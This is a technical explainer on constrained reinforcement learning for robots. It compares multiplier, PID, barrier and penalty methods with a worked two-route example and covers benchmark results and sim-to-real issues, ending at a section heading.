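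PPO-Lagrangian replaces the advantage A with A − λA_C. In each round the agent runs its current policy and records the costs, the algorithm updates λ from their average, and the policy takes several gradient steps with the new combined advantage. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) recommend estimating future reward and future cost with separate networks, because a single estimate of r − λc goes out of date whenever λ changes. They also divide the combined objective by 1 + λ, because a high multiplier would otherwise cause huge, destabilising policy updates. At λ = 24, this gives reward a weight of 4 per cent and cost 96 per cent.

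### What the duality theorem guarantees

Changing the order of play is harmless only if both orders lead to the same value of L. The difference between the two values is the duality gap. For the robot that chooses between a fast, risky route and a slow, safe one, the highest L for a given multiplier λ is 10 − 0.15λ when λ is below 20 and 6 + 0.05λ when it is above. This maximum is smallest at λ = 20, where L = 7. The best feasible policy also has a return of 7, so the gap is zero.

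Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that this holds generally, even though return and cost are non-convex functions of the policy. The theorem requires bounded rewards and costs, freedom to choose any probability distribution over actions, and at least one policy that meets every limit with some margin (Slater's condition).

For the proof, Paternain and colleagues describe a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits counting for less. Return and cost are weighted sums of these frequencies. Any two policies can be mixed in any proportion, meaning that a third policy has that mixture of their frequencies and therefore the same mixture of their returns and costs. The best achievable return, plotted against the limit d, is therefore a concave curve, and the multiplier is its slope.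 In the two-route problem, the curve is 6 + 20d until d reaches 0.2, so raising the limit by 0.01 within that range raises the best return by 0.2.

The result fails without randomisation. If the robot has to take the same route every time, the best feasible return falls to 6 but the minimum of the other calculation stays at 7, which leaves a gap of 1. The theorem also does not cover a limit of zero when costs cannot be negative, because no policy can then have a cost below the limit. In that case J_C − d is never negative, so the update can raise λ but never lower it.

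For neural networks, the theorem holds approximately. Paternain and colleagues bound the gap by a quantity proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where ε now measures how closely the network can imitate an arbitrary policy in the worst state. With rewards and costs of at most 1 per step, a multiplier of 20, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 21, compared with a maximum possible return of 100. They acknowledge that most networks in use do not meet the condition for a small ε, because these networks output only the centre, and sometimes the width, of a bell curve. If a policy has to send a robot left of a pillar a quarter of the time and right of it otherwise, actions drawn from a bell curve will sometimes steer the robot into the pillar.

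The theorem also assumes that the transition probabilities are known or at least fixed. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample in which a transition probability can take any value in a range and the policy is judged by the worst case. The duality gap is positive unless the range shrinks to a single value. This matters for robots because nobody knows exactly how a simulator differs from the real world.

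Even where the gap is zero, the theorem guarantees only that the right multiplier gives the right value of L, not the right policy. At λ = 20, all mixtures of the two routes still give the same L, including always taking the fast one. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that the policies that maximise L at the best multiplier always include the best constrained policies, but may include many others. They conclude that one cannot in general stop a multiplier method at some update and assume that its current policy is close to optimal.

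### Running the update

Suppose the robot starts with λ = 0 and η = 40. In each round it takes the best route for the current multiplier, or the slow route if there is a tie. A round on the fast route changes λ by 40 × (0.2 − 0.05) = +6, and a round on the slow route changes it by 40 × (0 − 0.05) = −2.

| Round | λ | Route | Expected cost | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fast | 0.2 | 6 |
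| 2 | 6 | Fast | 0.2 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | Fast | 0.2 | 18 |
| 4 | 18 | Fast | 0.2 | 24 |
| 5 | 24 | Slow | 0 | 22 |
| 6 | 22 | Slow | 0 | 20 |
| 7 | 20 | Slow | 0 | 18 |
| 8 | 18 | Fast | 0.2 | 24 |

The first four policies break the limit. From round 5 onwards, λ cycles through 24, 22, 20 and 18 forever. Over each cycle, the cost averages exactly 0.05 and the return averages 7, the same as for the best feasible policy. But each individual policy is either unsafe, with four times the permitted cost, or too cautious, with a return of 6. The robot always takes the slow route if the designer stops training after round 7, but always takes the fast one if training stops a round later.

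As long as λ stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the total excess cost so far. The robot therefore has to accumulate 0.5 of excess cost before λ reaches 20 and the robot changes its behaviour. A smaller η narrows the swings in λ but lets more excess cost build up before that change. With η = 4, λ eventually moves only between 19.8 and 20.4, but the robot takes the fast route for the first 34 rounds and still switches completely between routes afterwards.

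This robot responds immediately to each new multiplier, but a neural network needs many updates to change its behaviour, and λ keeps changing in the meantime. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran a multiplier method on the monitoring task described earlier, in which an agent must spend a third of its time in each of two regions. The multiplier for one region passed the switching point at about update 382,000, but the policy did not switch until about update 390,000. By then the multiplier had overshot, which made the violations larger.

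Policies that randomise smoothly can remove the cycle. Suppose the robot also gets a bonus for varying its choices, so that it takes the fast route with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^−(4 − 0.2λ)).

This probability falls gradually as λ rises, instead of dropping from 1 to 0 at λ = 20. With η = 40, the multiplier now climbs to about 25.5 and stays there, while p settles at one quarter. After ten updates, the expected cost is about 0.054. A small η helps because a large one makes λ jump across the range in which p changes. In this example, the oscillation returns when η exceeds about 267. Proofs of convergence typically require the multiplier to change much more slowly than the policy, but Stooke and colleagues point out that this allows many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

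A designer may still want a deterministic policy because it is easier to explain. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that allowing only deterministic policies can cause oscillation even without a multiplier. In their example, an agent has to keep its probability of failure below 0.85, and going left is quicker but riskier than going right. If the agent goes left once and plans to go right on later visits to the same state, its failure probability is 0.82, so the algorithm switches to going left. But a policy that always goes left has a failure probability of 0.89, so the algorithm switches back to going right, and the cycle repeats. Lee and colleagues warn that such a cycle is easy to mistake for random noise in a larger system.

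### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues treat training as a control problem in which the multiplier, λ, is the control and the cost limit is the target. The usual update is a form of integral control because λ adds up past differences between the cost and the limit. In one of their runs, the cost and the multiplier rose and fell a quarter of a cycle apart, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

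The two-route problem shows where the quarter cycle comes from. Let p change gradually, at the rate 4 − 0.2λ at which L increases with p, and let λ change at the rate α(0.2p − 0.05). If we ignore the bounds on p, its acceleration is

−0.04α(p − 1/4),

which is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. The cost swings around the limit indefinitely. As long as it is above the limit λ keeps rising, so λ reaches its peak only when the cost has already come back down, and the robot then becomes far too cautious.

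Their remedy is the standard controller of industrial engineering, called PID for its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

Here Δ = J_C − d is the current excess, I is the running total of past excesses (never allowed below zero), and ∂ is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The designer chooses the gains K_P, K_I and K_D. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the usual multiplier method.

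The proportional term responds to a violation immediately and disappears when the cost returns to the limit. In the spring equation, it acts as friction. A term of strength β adds −0.04β times the rate of change of p to the acceleration, so the swings die out while the resting point stays at one quarter. The integral term is still necessary because Δ and ∂ are both zero once the cost settles at the limit, and only the accumulated total can then supply the weight of 20 that keeps it there. The derivative term responds to a rising cost even before the limit is broken. It counts only increases, so it never slows an improvement. It can also react to noise. Stooke and colleagues smoothed the measurements used in the proportional and derivative terms.

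A proportional term can stop the oscillation only if the policy can settle between the extremes. Adding one with K_P = 40 to the run in the table shortens the first series of violations from four rounds to three. But the robot still ends up taking the fast route once in every four rounds, because no value of λ makes a mixture of routes better than the best single route.

The experiments used PPO on Safety Gym tasks, with robots ranging from a simple moving point to Doggo, a four-legged robot with 12 joints. When Doggo had to press buttons while avoiding hazards, the usual method made the cost oscillate widely. Adding a proportional term damped the oscillations at all four cost limits tested, from 50 to 200, and a derivative term removed the remaining overshoot. Raising K_I alone to 0.1 also suppressed the oscillations, but it lowered the return because the multiplier jumped between extremes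 and left the robot little chance to learn the task steadily. For K_I below 0.1, the proportional term reduced the total excess cost during training on all four tasks compared, so K_I needed less careful tuning.

Choosing gains is also difficult because the best multiplier λ depends on the units of reward and cost. If the designer multiplies every reward by 10, the best λ becomes 10 times larger. Stooke and colleagues solved this by rescaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. On a simple navigation task, training then proceeded almost identically whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

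Later evidence for PID control is mixed. *Saute RL* (2022), which introduces a competing method, reports no significant difference between PID multipliers and ordinary TRPO-Lagrangian even after a lot of tuning. On the Car Goal task, the average cost was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without, but one episode in a hundred had a cost above 83 with PID and above 64 without. This may not conflict with the results of Stooke and colleagues, because in their experiments the proportional term no longer reduced violations once K_I was high. The term's value therefore depends on how the designer has tuned the ordinary method. The gains may also need retuning for each task. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to fix this in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* with a controller that estimates disturbances during training. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for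 State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes oscillation as a widely recognised problem, even for methods with a single multiplier.

### Using the cycle instead of suppressing it

The cycling robot behaves correctly on average, so one could save all its policies and pick one at random for each trip. In the two-route problem, picking from the policies in one complete cycle selects the fast route a quarter of the time. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider this impractical for neural networks. It would require storing a long sequence of networks, and averaging their parameters into a single network does not average their behaviour.

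Their alternative, state augmentation, makes the multiplier an additional input to the policy. During training, the algorithm samples many values of λ and trains one network to maximize the weighted reward for each. It updates λ only once the robot is put to work. The robot starts with λ = 0, acts for a fixed number of steps and measures how far it has exceeded or fallen short of each requirement. It then adjusts the multipliers, which keep a running record of how far behind it is on each requirement, and continues.

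With η = 40, a robot trained this way for the two-route problem would follow the same cycle as in the table, taking the fast route on every fourth trip. The robot is now meant to switch between policies, and it does so without relearning anything. In the monitoring task, the policy switched at the update where the multiplier crossed the threshold, instead of 8,000 updates later. No single stretch of the run met the requirement exactly, but the average over all of them was one third.

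Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages meet every requirement with probability one, and that the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most ηB²/2, where B is the largest amount by which a single step can miss or exceed a requirement. They assume that some policy meets every requirement with a margin and that the measurements of what the robot has done are unbiased. They tested the method on an agent that had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions of a square. All 100 runs, each 200,000 steps long, met all four requirements.

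This suits patrols or energy budgets, where a shortfall today can be made up tomorrow, but it is less suitable for collisions. A robot that starts with λ = 0 takes the fast route on its first four trips, and later deliberately takes a risk because the previous three trips were safe. A real robot would also observe collisions rather than expected costs. If it updated λ after each trip, a single collision would add 38 to λ and keep the robot on the slow route for the next 10 to 19 trips. The average would still meet the limit, but only because the robot takes the slow route after it has hit something.

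### Logarithmic barriers

Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, replace the multiplier with a barrier. Interior-point policy optimisation (IPO) uses PPO to maximise the return plus a term for each limit:

log(d − J_C(π))/t.

The designer chooses t. As the cost approaches the limit, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity, so a policy that starts on the safe side should never find it worthwhile to cross. In the two-route problem, IPO maximises

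6 + 4p + log(0.05 − 0.2p)/t.

For t above 1, the best choice is p = 1/4 − 1/(4t). With t = 20, the robot takes the fast route 23.75 per cent of the time, for an expected cost of 0.0475 and a return of 6.95. It gives up 1/t, or 0.05, of return. Liu and colleagues prove that with m limits, the loss in PPO's approximate objective is at most m/t.

The slope of the barrier acts as a multiplier equal to 1/(t(d − J_C)). At an expected cost of 0.0475, it is exactly 20, the value around which the other method's multiplier oscillated. The barrier's multiplier depends only on the current cost, so there is no delay from having to reduce an accumulated total.

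The barrier needs a feasible starting policy because the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. A robot that begins by always taking the fast route is 0.15 over the limit, so IPO cannot calculate its objective. Untrained policies often break limits, and the designer must first make them safe with another method. Noise causes a similar problem later in training. If the robot above estimates its cost from 400 trips, the expected number of collisions is 19, and the limit corresponds to 20. More than 40% of the time, it will record 20 or more by chance, which leaves the objective undefined even though the policy is feasible. A larger t makes this worse because the best policy moves closer to the limit, where, as *CSPO* notes, the gradients are steeper.

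Liu and colleagues compared IPO with CPO and a multiplier method on three simulated tasks, with ten runs each. IPO achieved a higher return than CPO at a lower cost, but took longer to converge. The multiplier method sometimes matched IPO but varied more during training. It performed worst on the point-mass version of Circle, which they attributed to a poor choice of starting multiplier and step size, so that result reflects the difficulty of finding these settings more than the limits of the method. IPO's single setting, t, was easier to tune because raising it increased both return and cost, so they could use binary search to look for a good value.

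The barrier also pushes the cost well below the limit. In Point-Gather, where the agent collects apples and should avoid bombs, Liu and colleagues relaxed the limit to one bomb per episode. An untrained policy collected about 0.8. CPO ended at about 1 and IPO at about 0.25, although both earned nearly as much reward as the corresponding algorithms without constraints. The extra margin is good for safety if it sacrifices little reward, but it means that the designer's limit alone no longer determines the result.

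### Clipped penalties

Penalised proximal policy optimisation (P3O) charges nothing inside the limit and a fixed rate κ for any excess, the kind of penalty that can match a constraint exactly. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* turns this into an algorithm by applying PPO's clipping to both reward and cost. With ρ as the probability ratio and π_k as the current policy, P3O maximises

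E[min(ρA, clip(ρ)A)] − κ · max(0, E[max(ρA_C, clip(ρ)A_C)] + (1 − γ)(J_C(π_k) − d)).

The inner maximum makes the cost estimate pessimistic. When the policy changes a lot, the formula counts the full increase in cost from harmful actions but only part of the saving from safe ones. The last term accounts for how far the current policy's cost is already above or below the limit. A task with several limits needs one such penalty for each.

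The table compares the weight that the two methods put on cost in the two-route problem, with a limit of 0.05.

| Expected cost | Barrier, t = 20 | Penalty, κ = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.045 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.0475 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.049 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.06 | undefined | 30 |

P3O can start from an unsafe policy because its penalty is defined everywhere and pushes the cost down whenever it exceeds the limit. But the penalty's weight jumps from 0 to 30 at the limit. Just inside the limit, the penalty does not discourage higher costs, so an update of ordinary size can carry the policy over, and the next update pushes it back. This should make the cost hover around the limit, with smaller swings for smaller steps, and the reported results are consistent with this. In Point-Gather with a limit of 0.5, P3O had an average cost of 0.51 over five runs. In Ant-Circle with a limit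 of 50, its cost was 46 and its return 254. PPO-Lagrangian stayed much further inside the limit there, with a cost of 28 and a return of 190, and its learning curves fluctuated the most of all the methods.

The designer still has to choose κ, which must exceed the largest multiplier that the problem requires (20 for the two routes). That multiplier is unknown in advance. P3O, like CPO, evaluates a new policy using states that the old policy visited, and the worst-case error from doing so grows in proportion to κ, so setting κ very high is not a solution. The algorithm can instead raise κ step by step up to a ceiling, or rescale all advantages to a standard range. With rescaling, a single fixed κ worked well across the tasks tested.

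## How stable is constrained training in benchmark tests?

Developers usually choose the tasks on which they test their own algorithms. Results are worse in benchmarks, which test several algorithms on the same tasks with the same limit. Constrained training usually removes most of an unconstrained agent's unsafe behaviour, but the average cost often settles above the limit, and two runs of the same algorithm can produce very different results. Algorithms published since 2025 are more consistent, though mostly in their developers' own experiments.

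### Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym in 2019 around three simulated robots. Point moves on a flat surface with one motor for turning and one for driving. Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. Each robot has three tasks: reaching a series of goals, pressing the correct one of several buttons, and pushing a box to a goal. Each task has two constrained levels, the second much more crowded than the first, for a total of 18 environments. The things to avoid include hazard areas, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving "gremlins". Their positions change at the start of every episode, so the agent can't memorise a safe path.

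An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step with an unsafe event adds 1 to the episode's cost. The cost limit was 25 per episode, equivalent to unsafe events in 2.5 per cent of the steps. Ray and colleagues trained each algorithm three times per environment, each time with a different random seed (the number that fixes the computer's random choices). Training took 10 million steps for Point and Car and 100 million for Doggo.

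Ray and colleagues measured the policy's return, its cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the total training cost divided by the number of steps. An agent that ends up safe but does a lot of damage while learning has a high cost rate. At a rate of 0.025, the average training episode just meets the limit. They concede that a run with large swings in cost can have the same cost rate as a steady one, so this measure doesn't always show the oscillation that multiplier methods are prone to.

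The table gives averages over all 18 environments, relative to PPO without constraints. "Violation" is the excess over the limit as a fraction of PPO's excess.

| Algorithm | Return | Cost rate | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.004 | 1.132 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.646 | 0.593 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.245 | 0.026 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.265 | 0.018 |

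If PPO had a cost of 125 on a task with a limit of 25, a violation of 0.026 would mean a cost of about 28, and CPO's violation of 0.593 would mean a cost of about 84. The multiplier methods came close to the limit but lost at least two thirds of the return.

How much return the constrained methods lost depended heavily on the robot. TRPO-Lagrangian kept 0.565 of PPO's return with Point but only 0.054 with Doggo, and PPO-Lagrangian's return with Doggo was 0.0. Doggo was not too difficult to control, since unconstrained training had taught it to walk and do the tasks. With the Lagrangian methods, it stayed near the cost limit by achieving almost nothing. CPO kept 0.552 of PPO's return with Doggo, but its constraint violation was 1.065, slightly worse than that of PPO, which ignored costs.

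These results reversed the 2017 ranking, when CPO held its cost near the limit and the multiplier method overshot. OpenAI called the multiplier methods "surprisingly better than CPO". Joshua Achiam was the lead author of the CPO paper and a co-author of the Safety Gym one, so bias against CPO is unlikely to explain the result. Ray and colleagues blame CPO's approximation errors and infer that the new tasks are harder. They also left out the cost shaping that had given CPO a margin of safety in most of the 2017 tasks. They did not measure the effect of this omission, so part of the reversal may come from testing a weaker version of CPO.

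Ray and colleagues tuned the settings of each type of algorithm by hand and warn that the results may not show any of them at its best. Tuning alone probably doesn't explain the gap in violations between CPO and the multiplier methods, but it could explain the gap between the two multiplier methods, especially with three runs per environment.

### Later comparisons

OmniSafe is an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms. Its developers tested 16 constrained algorithms on 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, again with a cost limit of 25, and published the results in OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*. CPO's average cost was under the limit on all six tasks with a speed limit and over it on all eight navigation tasks, where it ranged from 29 to 49. This helps reconcile the 2017 and 2019 results, because CPO seems to stay under the limit more reliably when the cost depends on the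 robot's own speed than when the robot must avoid obstacles. The 2026 comparison in *CSPO* showed a similar split. In OmniSafe's tests, TRPO-Lagrangian did better than CPO at navigation, with an average cost below 27 on five of the eight tasks, though only two of those averages were under the limit.

Costs varied widely around their averages. PPO-Lagrangian's spread was larger than its average cost on every navigation task. In the harder button task with Car, for example, its cost was 48 ± 103. TRPO-Lagrangian's cost with a running humanoid was 59.6 ± 117.4. Five runs would produce almost exactly these figures if four had a cost of about 1 and the fifth had a cost of about 294. If that is what happened, no run had a cost near the average, and a designer who trained only once would have had a one-in-five chance of getting a very unsafe policy.

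PID control of the multiplier reduced PPO-Lagrangian's spread on all eight navigation tasks. It also reduced the reward on all eight, and the average cost was within the limit on only two.

Only two of the 16 algorithms kept their average cost within the limit on every task. Both end an episode once it has used up its cost allowance, and on several tasks their cost was exactly 25 with no spread. The stopping rule caused these results, so they are weak evidence of how stably the agent learned. The robot still used its whole allowance, and outside a simulator something would have to stop it safely.

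In *GUARD*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to eight types of robot, including arms and a drone, and 72 sets of tests. They built every algorithm on TRPO with networks of the same size, so that differences in the results would come from the safety method. The multiplier methods were the safest overall. CPO and its projection-based variant kept more of the reward but became less safe with complex robots, much as in Safety Gym. Replacing fixed hazards with "ghosts" that move towards the robot made the differences in safety clearer.

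One of the multiplier methods in GUARD used a network to set a separate multiplier for each state. Its reward was steadier across robots than TRPO-Lagrangian's, but it was less safe, with higher costs, particularly for the swimming robot and the ant.

Zhao and colleagues set the cost limit to zero, where a multiplier can only rise. This probably helped the multiplier methods on safety and hurt them on reward. In GUARD, CPO kept its reward at the expense of safety. It had the opposite fault in the SB-TRPO experiments, which also used a limit of zero. The tasks and the implementations differ, and either could explain the conflicting results.

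### Long violations and short ones

A robot that briefly crosses the edge of a forbidden area ten times may be in less danger than one that spends ten consecutive steps in the middle of it, but the total cost is the same. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, therefore measured the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps as a fraction of the episode. For each third of training, they took the highest value from each batch of training data and averaged the highest tenth of these.

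On the hardest level of the study's own test task, a simple two-dimensional one, CPO and a multiplier method called WCSAC had the same cost rate, 0.11. In the last third of training, however, CPO's longest violations lasted 20 per cent of an episode and WCSAC's lasted 50 per cent. If anything, the comparison is unfair to CPO, because CPO collected ten episodes per batch and WCSAC collected one, and the worst of ten episodes tends to be worse than a single episode. For the same reason, the study's results are less convincing where they favour the algorithms that collected one episode at a time.

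The new measure can also be misleading on its own. On three levels of the same task, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to take a short route straight through the forbidden area. Its violations were brief, but its final cost was at least 9, above the limit of 5.

Eckel and colleagues also compared CPO with TRPO-Lagrangian on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and three runs each, and neither algorithm was consistently safer. When the Point robot had to drive in a circle between boundaries, CPO's final cost was 13 and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 75, and CPO also had the higher return. When the robot had to reach goals, CPO's cost was 43 and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 27.

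The goal task allows a direct comparison with OmniSafe, which used the same limit and the same 10 million steps of training.

| Algorithm | Return, OmniSafe | Cost, OmniSafe | Return, Eckel and colleagues | Cost, Eckel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 20.5 | 28.8 | −0.4 | 42.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.5 | 23.0 | −1.6 | 27.1 |

Both algorithms learned the task in one set of experiments, and neither learned it in the other. The difference in return between the two implementations is about ten times the difference between the two algorithms. A researcher who compares a new method with a poorly configured version of CPO can therefore report a large improvement that has little to do with the new method.

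### Penalties that start before the limit

Several recent algorithms try to prevent the swings by acting earlier. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the abrupt start of P3O's penalty at the limit destabilises training. Their algorithm, IP3O, replaces P3O's penalty with a smooth curve. If x is the estimated excess over the limit, the penalty is

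ηx if x ≥ 0, and ηα(e^(x/α) − 1) if x < 0.

Above the limit, this is the same as P3O's penalty with η in place of κ. Below the limit, it is slightly negative, which gives the agent a small bonus for leaving a margin. The bonus levels off, so the agent gains little by retreating much further and neglecting its task. The setting α determines the margin's width.

*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the multiplier's late reaction and the overshoot that follows. It uses a logarithmic barrier like IPO's, with a setting τ in place of t. When the cost comes within 1/τ² of the limit, the curve continues as a straight line of slope τ, so the penalty remains defined when the policy breaks the limit. This solves IPO's main practical problem. Near the limit, the method also gives the agent a bonus intended to encourage exploration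 that lowers the cost. The method is abbreviated PCPO but is unrelated to the older projection-based algorithm with the same abbreviation.

The table shows each penalty's weight on cost in the two-route problem. The limit is 0.05, and keeping the robot at that limit requires a weight of 20.

| Expected cost | P3O, κ = 30 | IP3O, η = 30, α = 0.01 | Proactive method, τ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
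| 0.03 | 0 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.045 | 0 | 18.2 | 6.7 |
| 0.0475 | 0 | 23.4 | 13.3 |
| 0.049 | 0 | 27.1 | 30 |
| 0.06 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

With the two new penalties, IP3O and the proactive method (without its exploration bonus), the weight rises gradually. The robot settles where the weight passes 20, at an expected cost of 0.0459 with IP3O and 0.0483 with the proactive method. The returns are 6.92 and 6.97, compared with 7 for the best feasible policy.

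Hazra and colleagues state a theorem that IP3O's penalised problem has the same solution as the constrained one whenever η is at least as large as the required multiplier. The two-route problem is a counterexample, because with η = 30 the robot stops short of the limit. Elsewhere in the paper, they acknowledge that the penalty restricts the best achievable reward. Here the robot loses little reward and gains a margin of safety, but the designer's limit no longer fully determines the result.

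IP3O was tested with a limit of 25 on speed-limit tasks, on the goal and button tasks with Point and Car, and on four tasks from another simulator, Bullet Safety Gym. The algorithms it was compared with came from OmniSafe. The paper gives the results mainly as graphs. IP3O had the lowest overall violations on the speed-limit and Bullet tasks. On the goal and button tasks, where α was 0.1 instead of 0.5 or 1, its violations were slightly above the best competitor's and it often exceeded the limit.

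The formula suggests why. With α = 0.1 and the paper's η of 20, the weight falls from 20 at the limit to 0.13 at a cost of 24.5. If the measured cost varies by several units between batches, a margin this narrow hardly differs from P3O's sudden start. Even with α = 0.5, the weight is only 2.7 at a cost of 24. The designer therefore also has to tune α to the noise in the task.

Yang and colleagues report further results for the proactive method, from six runs per task. The table compares it with TRPO-Lagrangian, and the ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals for the cost.

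| Task | Limit | Return, TRPO-Lagrangian | Cost, TRPO-Lagrangian | Return, proactive | Cost, proactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 1,307 | 260 ± 40 | 1,342 | 240 ± 3 |
| Walker | 333 | 2,786 | 296 ± 61 | 3,573 | 313 ± 18 |
| Ant | 465 | 3,444 | 467 ± 110 | 3,752 | 448 ± 9 |
| Half-cheetah | 450 | 3,303 | 515 ± 294 | 3,747 | 432 ± 16 |
| Point Circle | 100 | 48.3 | 102 ± 20 | 49.5 | 89 ± 4 |
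| Car Circle | 100 | 19.0 | 108 ± 10 | 20.1 | 89 ± 2 |

The proactive method met every limit and had the highest return of the five algorithms compared on every task. Its confidence intervals for cost were 3 to 18 times narrower than TRPO-Lagrangian's. There are several reasons to doubt that the comparison was fair, but if it was, these results are excellent.

The speed-task limits are very loose. They are set at half the cost of an unconstrained agent, which allows the ant to exceed its speed limit in nearly half of its steps. On nominally the same hopper task, OmniSafe reports a return of 1,392 for TRPO-Lagrangian at a cost of only 11. This return is higher than that of either algorithm in the table, at less than a twentieth of the cost. For the walker, OmniSafe reports a TRPO-Lagrangian return of 3,207 at a cost of 15, compared with a return of 2,786 in the table.

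Hyperparameter settings may explain part of the gap. Yang and colleagues capped TRPO-Lagrangian's multiplier at 2, but the weight in their own penalty could reach 20. If a task needed a weight above 2, the multiplier method could not enforce the constraint. They also tuned one coefficient of the exploration bonus separately for each setting, because its best value varied between tasks and even between random seeds.

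The advantage in stability was smaller when the trained speed-task policies were tested with ten new seeds. For the hopper and the ant, the two methods had nearly equal confidence intervals, and the proactive method slightly exceeded both limits (252.5 against 250, and 465.9 against 465). This test measures variation in the behaviour of finished policies, so it doesn't contradict the steadier learning curves, but it suggests that the finished policies differ less than the main table implies.

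Yang and colleagues also claim to prove that their method accumulates fewer violations than multiplier methods, and that the gap grows without limit. They compare lower bounds on how much each method improves per update. A method with a higher lower bound need not do better in practice, so the proof doesn't establish the claim.

### Unsafe policies early in training

An untrained policy may be so far over the limit that CPO has to fall back on its recovery step. *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by combining CPO's trust region with a penalty of σ per unit of excess cost. Because the policy is allowed to exceed the limit with this penalty, the update always has a solution.

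For the two-parameter robot that was 1.2 over its limit, the penalised problem with σ = 10 gives the step (−0.87, 0.50). This step lowers the cost by 0.87 and the return by 0.6, while CPO's recovery step lowers them by 1 and 3. The penalised step achieves most of the cost reduction possible within the trust region and also lengthens the robot's stride. A larger σ brings the step closer to CPO's.

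Sun and colleagues prove that, for an idealised version of the algorithm with a large enough σ, violations never increase from one update to the next and a feasible policy stays feasible while its return improves. The idealised version allows for the full margin of error in every estimate. The practical algorithm, like CPO, limits the KL divergence instead, which weakens the guarantee to a bound on the worst-case violation. They report better return and constraint satisfaction than the other algorithms on most, but not all, of their tasks.

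Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026), in *SafeMPO*, also target early training, when the policy has little information about where the limits are. SafeMPO makes the policy a little safer at each update instead of projecting it straight onto the feasible set. It first computes an improved policy, which need not be one a neural network can represent, and then trains the network to copy it. The computed policy is guaranteed to move towards the feasible set, but, as with FOCOPS, the practical result depends on how accurately the network copies it. Mattick and colleagues report that even the simplest algorithm based on their theory matched or beat highly tuned competitors on difficult constrained tasks.

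### Reduced, but not removed

The new penalties correct defects in the older ones. A penalty weight that rises before the limit is reached reacts sooner than an accumulated multiplier, and an update that always has a solution is better than one that must abandon the task to recover. I expect these changes to make a difference, and the narrower intervals on the speed-limit tasks suggest that they do. I have less trust in the size of the reported gains, because most come from the developers' own runs of competing methods, and the CPO results on the goal task show how much such runs can differ.

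Navigation among obstacles with a limit of 25 is still the harder test. IP3O, the recent penalty method, often broke the limit on the goal and button tasks. All of these experiments took place in simulators, where an algorithm can practice for millions of steps and a bad run wastes only computing time. Someone training a policy for a particular robot would be wise to run the algorithm several times and measure the cost of each finished policy separately, because a good average over published runs is weak evidence about the one policy the robot will use.

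## What have robots trained in simulation under constraints done in the real world?

Four-legged robots trained in simulation under constraints have walked hiking trails and climbed stairs and platforms almost as tall as themselves. More recently, a humanoid and a small drone have also run policies trained this way. Few studies measured whether the physical robot stayed within its limits, and those that did measured only a few quantities over short periods. They found that violations were mostly rare. The clearest failures came from policies that had met their limits only on average across many simulated versions of the robot.

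### Preparing for an inaccurate simulator

In zero-shot transfer, engineers train a policy in a simulator and run it on a real robot with no further training. One graphics processor can simulate thousands of robots at once, but no simulator matches a real robot exactly. The real floor may be more slippery than the simulated one, or the motors may respond later, and a policy that depends on the simulated values can fail.

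The usual remedy is domain randomisation, training on many versions of the simulated robot with different physical properties. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, varied the sensor noise, motor and ground friction, the delay in the control system, and the position and shape of the feet. A policy that works across the whole range should also work on the real robot, if the real robot's properties fall within that range.

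A constraint is easy to add to this scheme by having the policy maximise its average return over all the simulated versions while keeping its average cost within the limit. In *SPiDR* (2025), As, Qu and colleagues show why this can be unsafe. Suppose that the fast route in the two-route problem has an expected cost of 0.1 on a floor with good grip and 0.3 on a slippery one, and that the simulator uses each floor half the time. The average is 0.2, as before, so the robot takes the fast route a quarter of the time and its average cost is exactly 0.05. If the real floor is slippery, the average cost rises to 0.075, which is 50 per cent over the limit, even though the simulator included this floor and no violation appeared in training.

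### Eleven constraints on a walking robot

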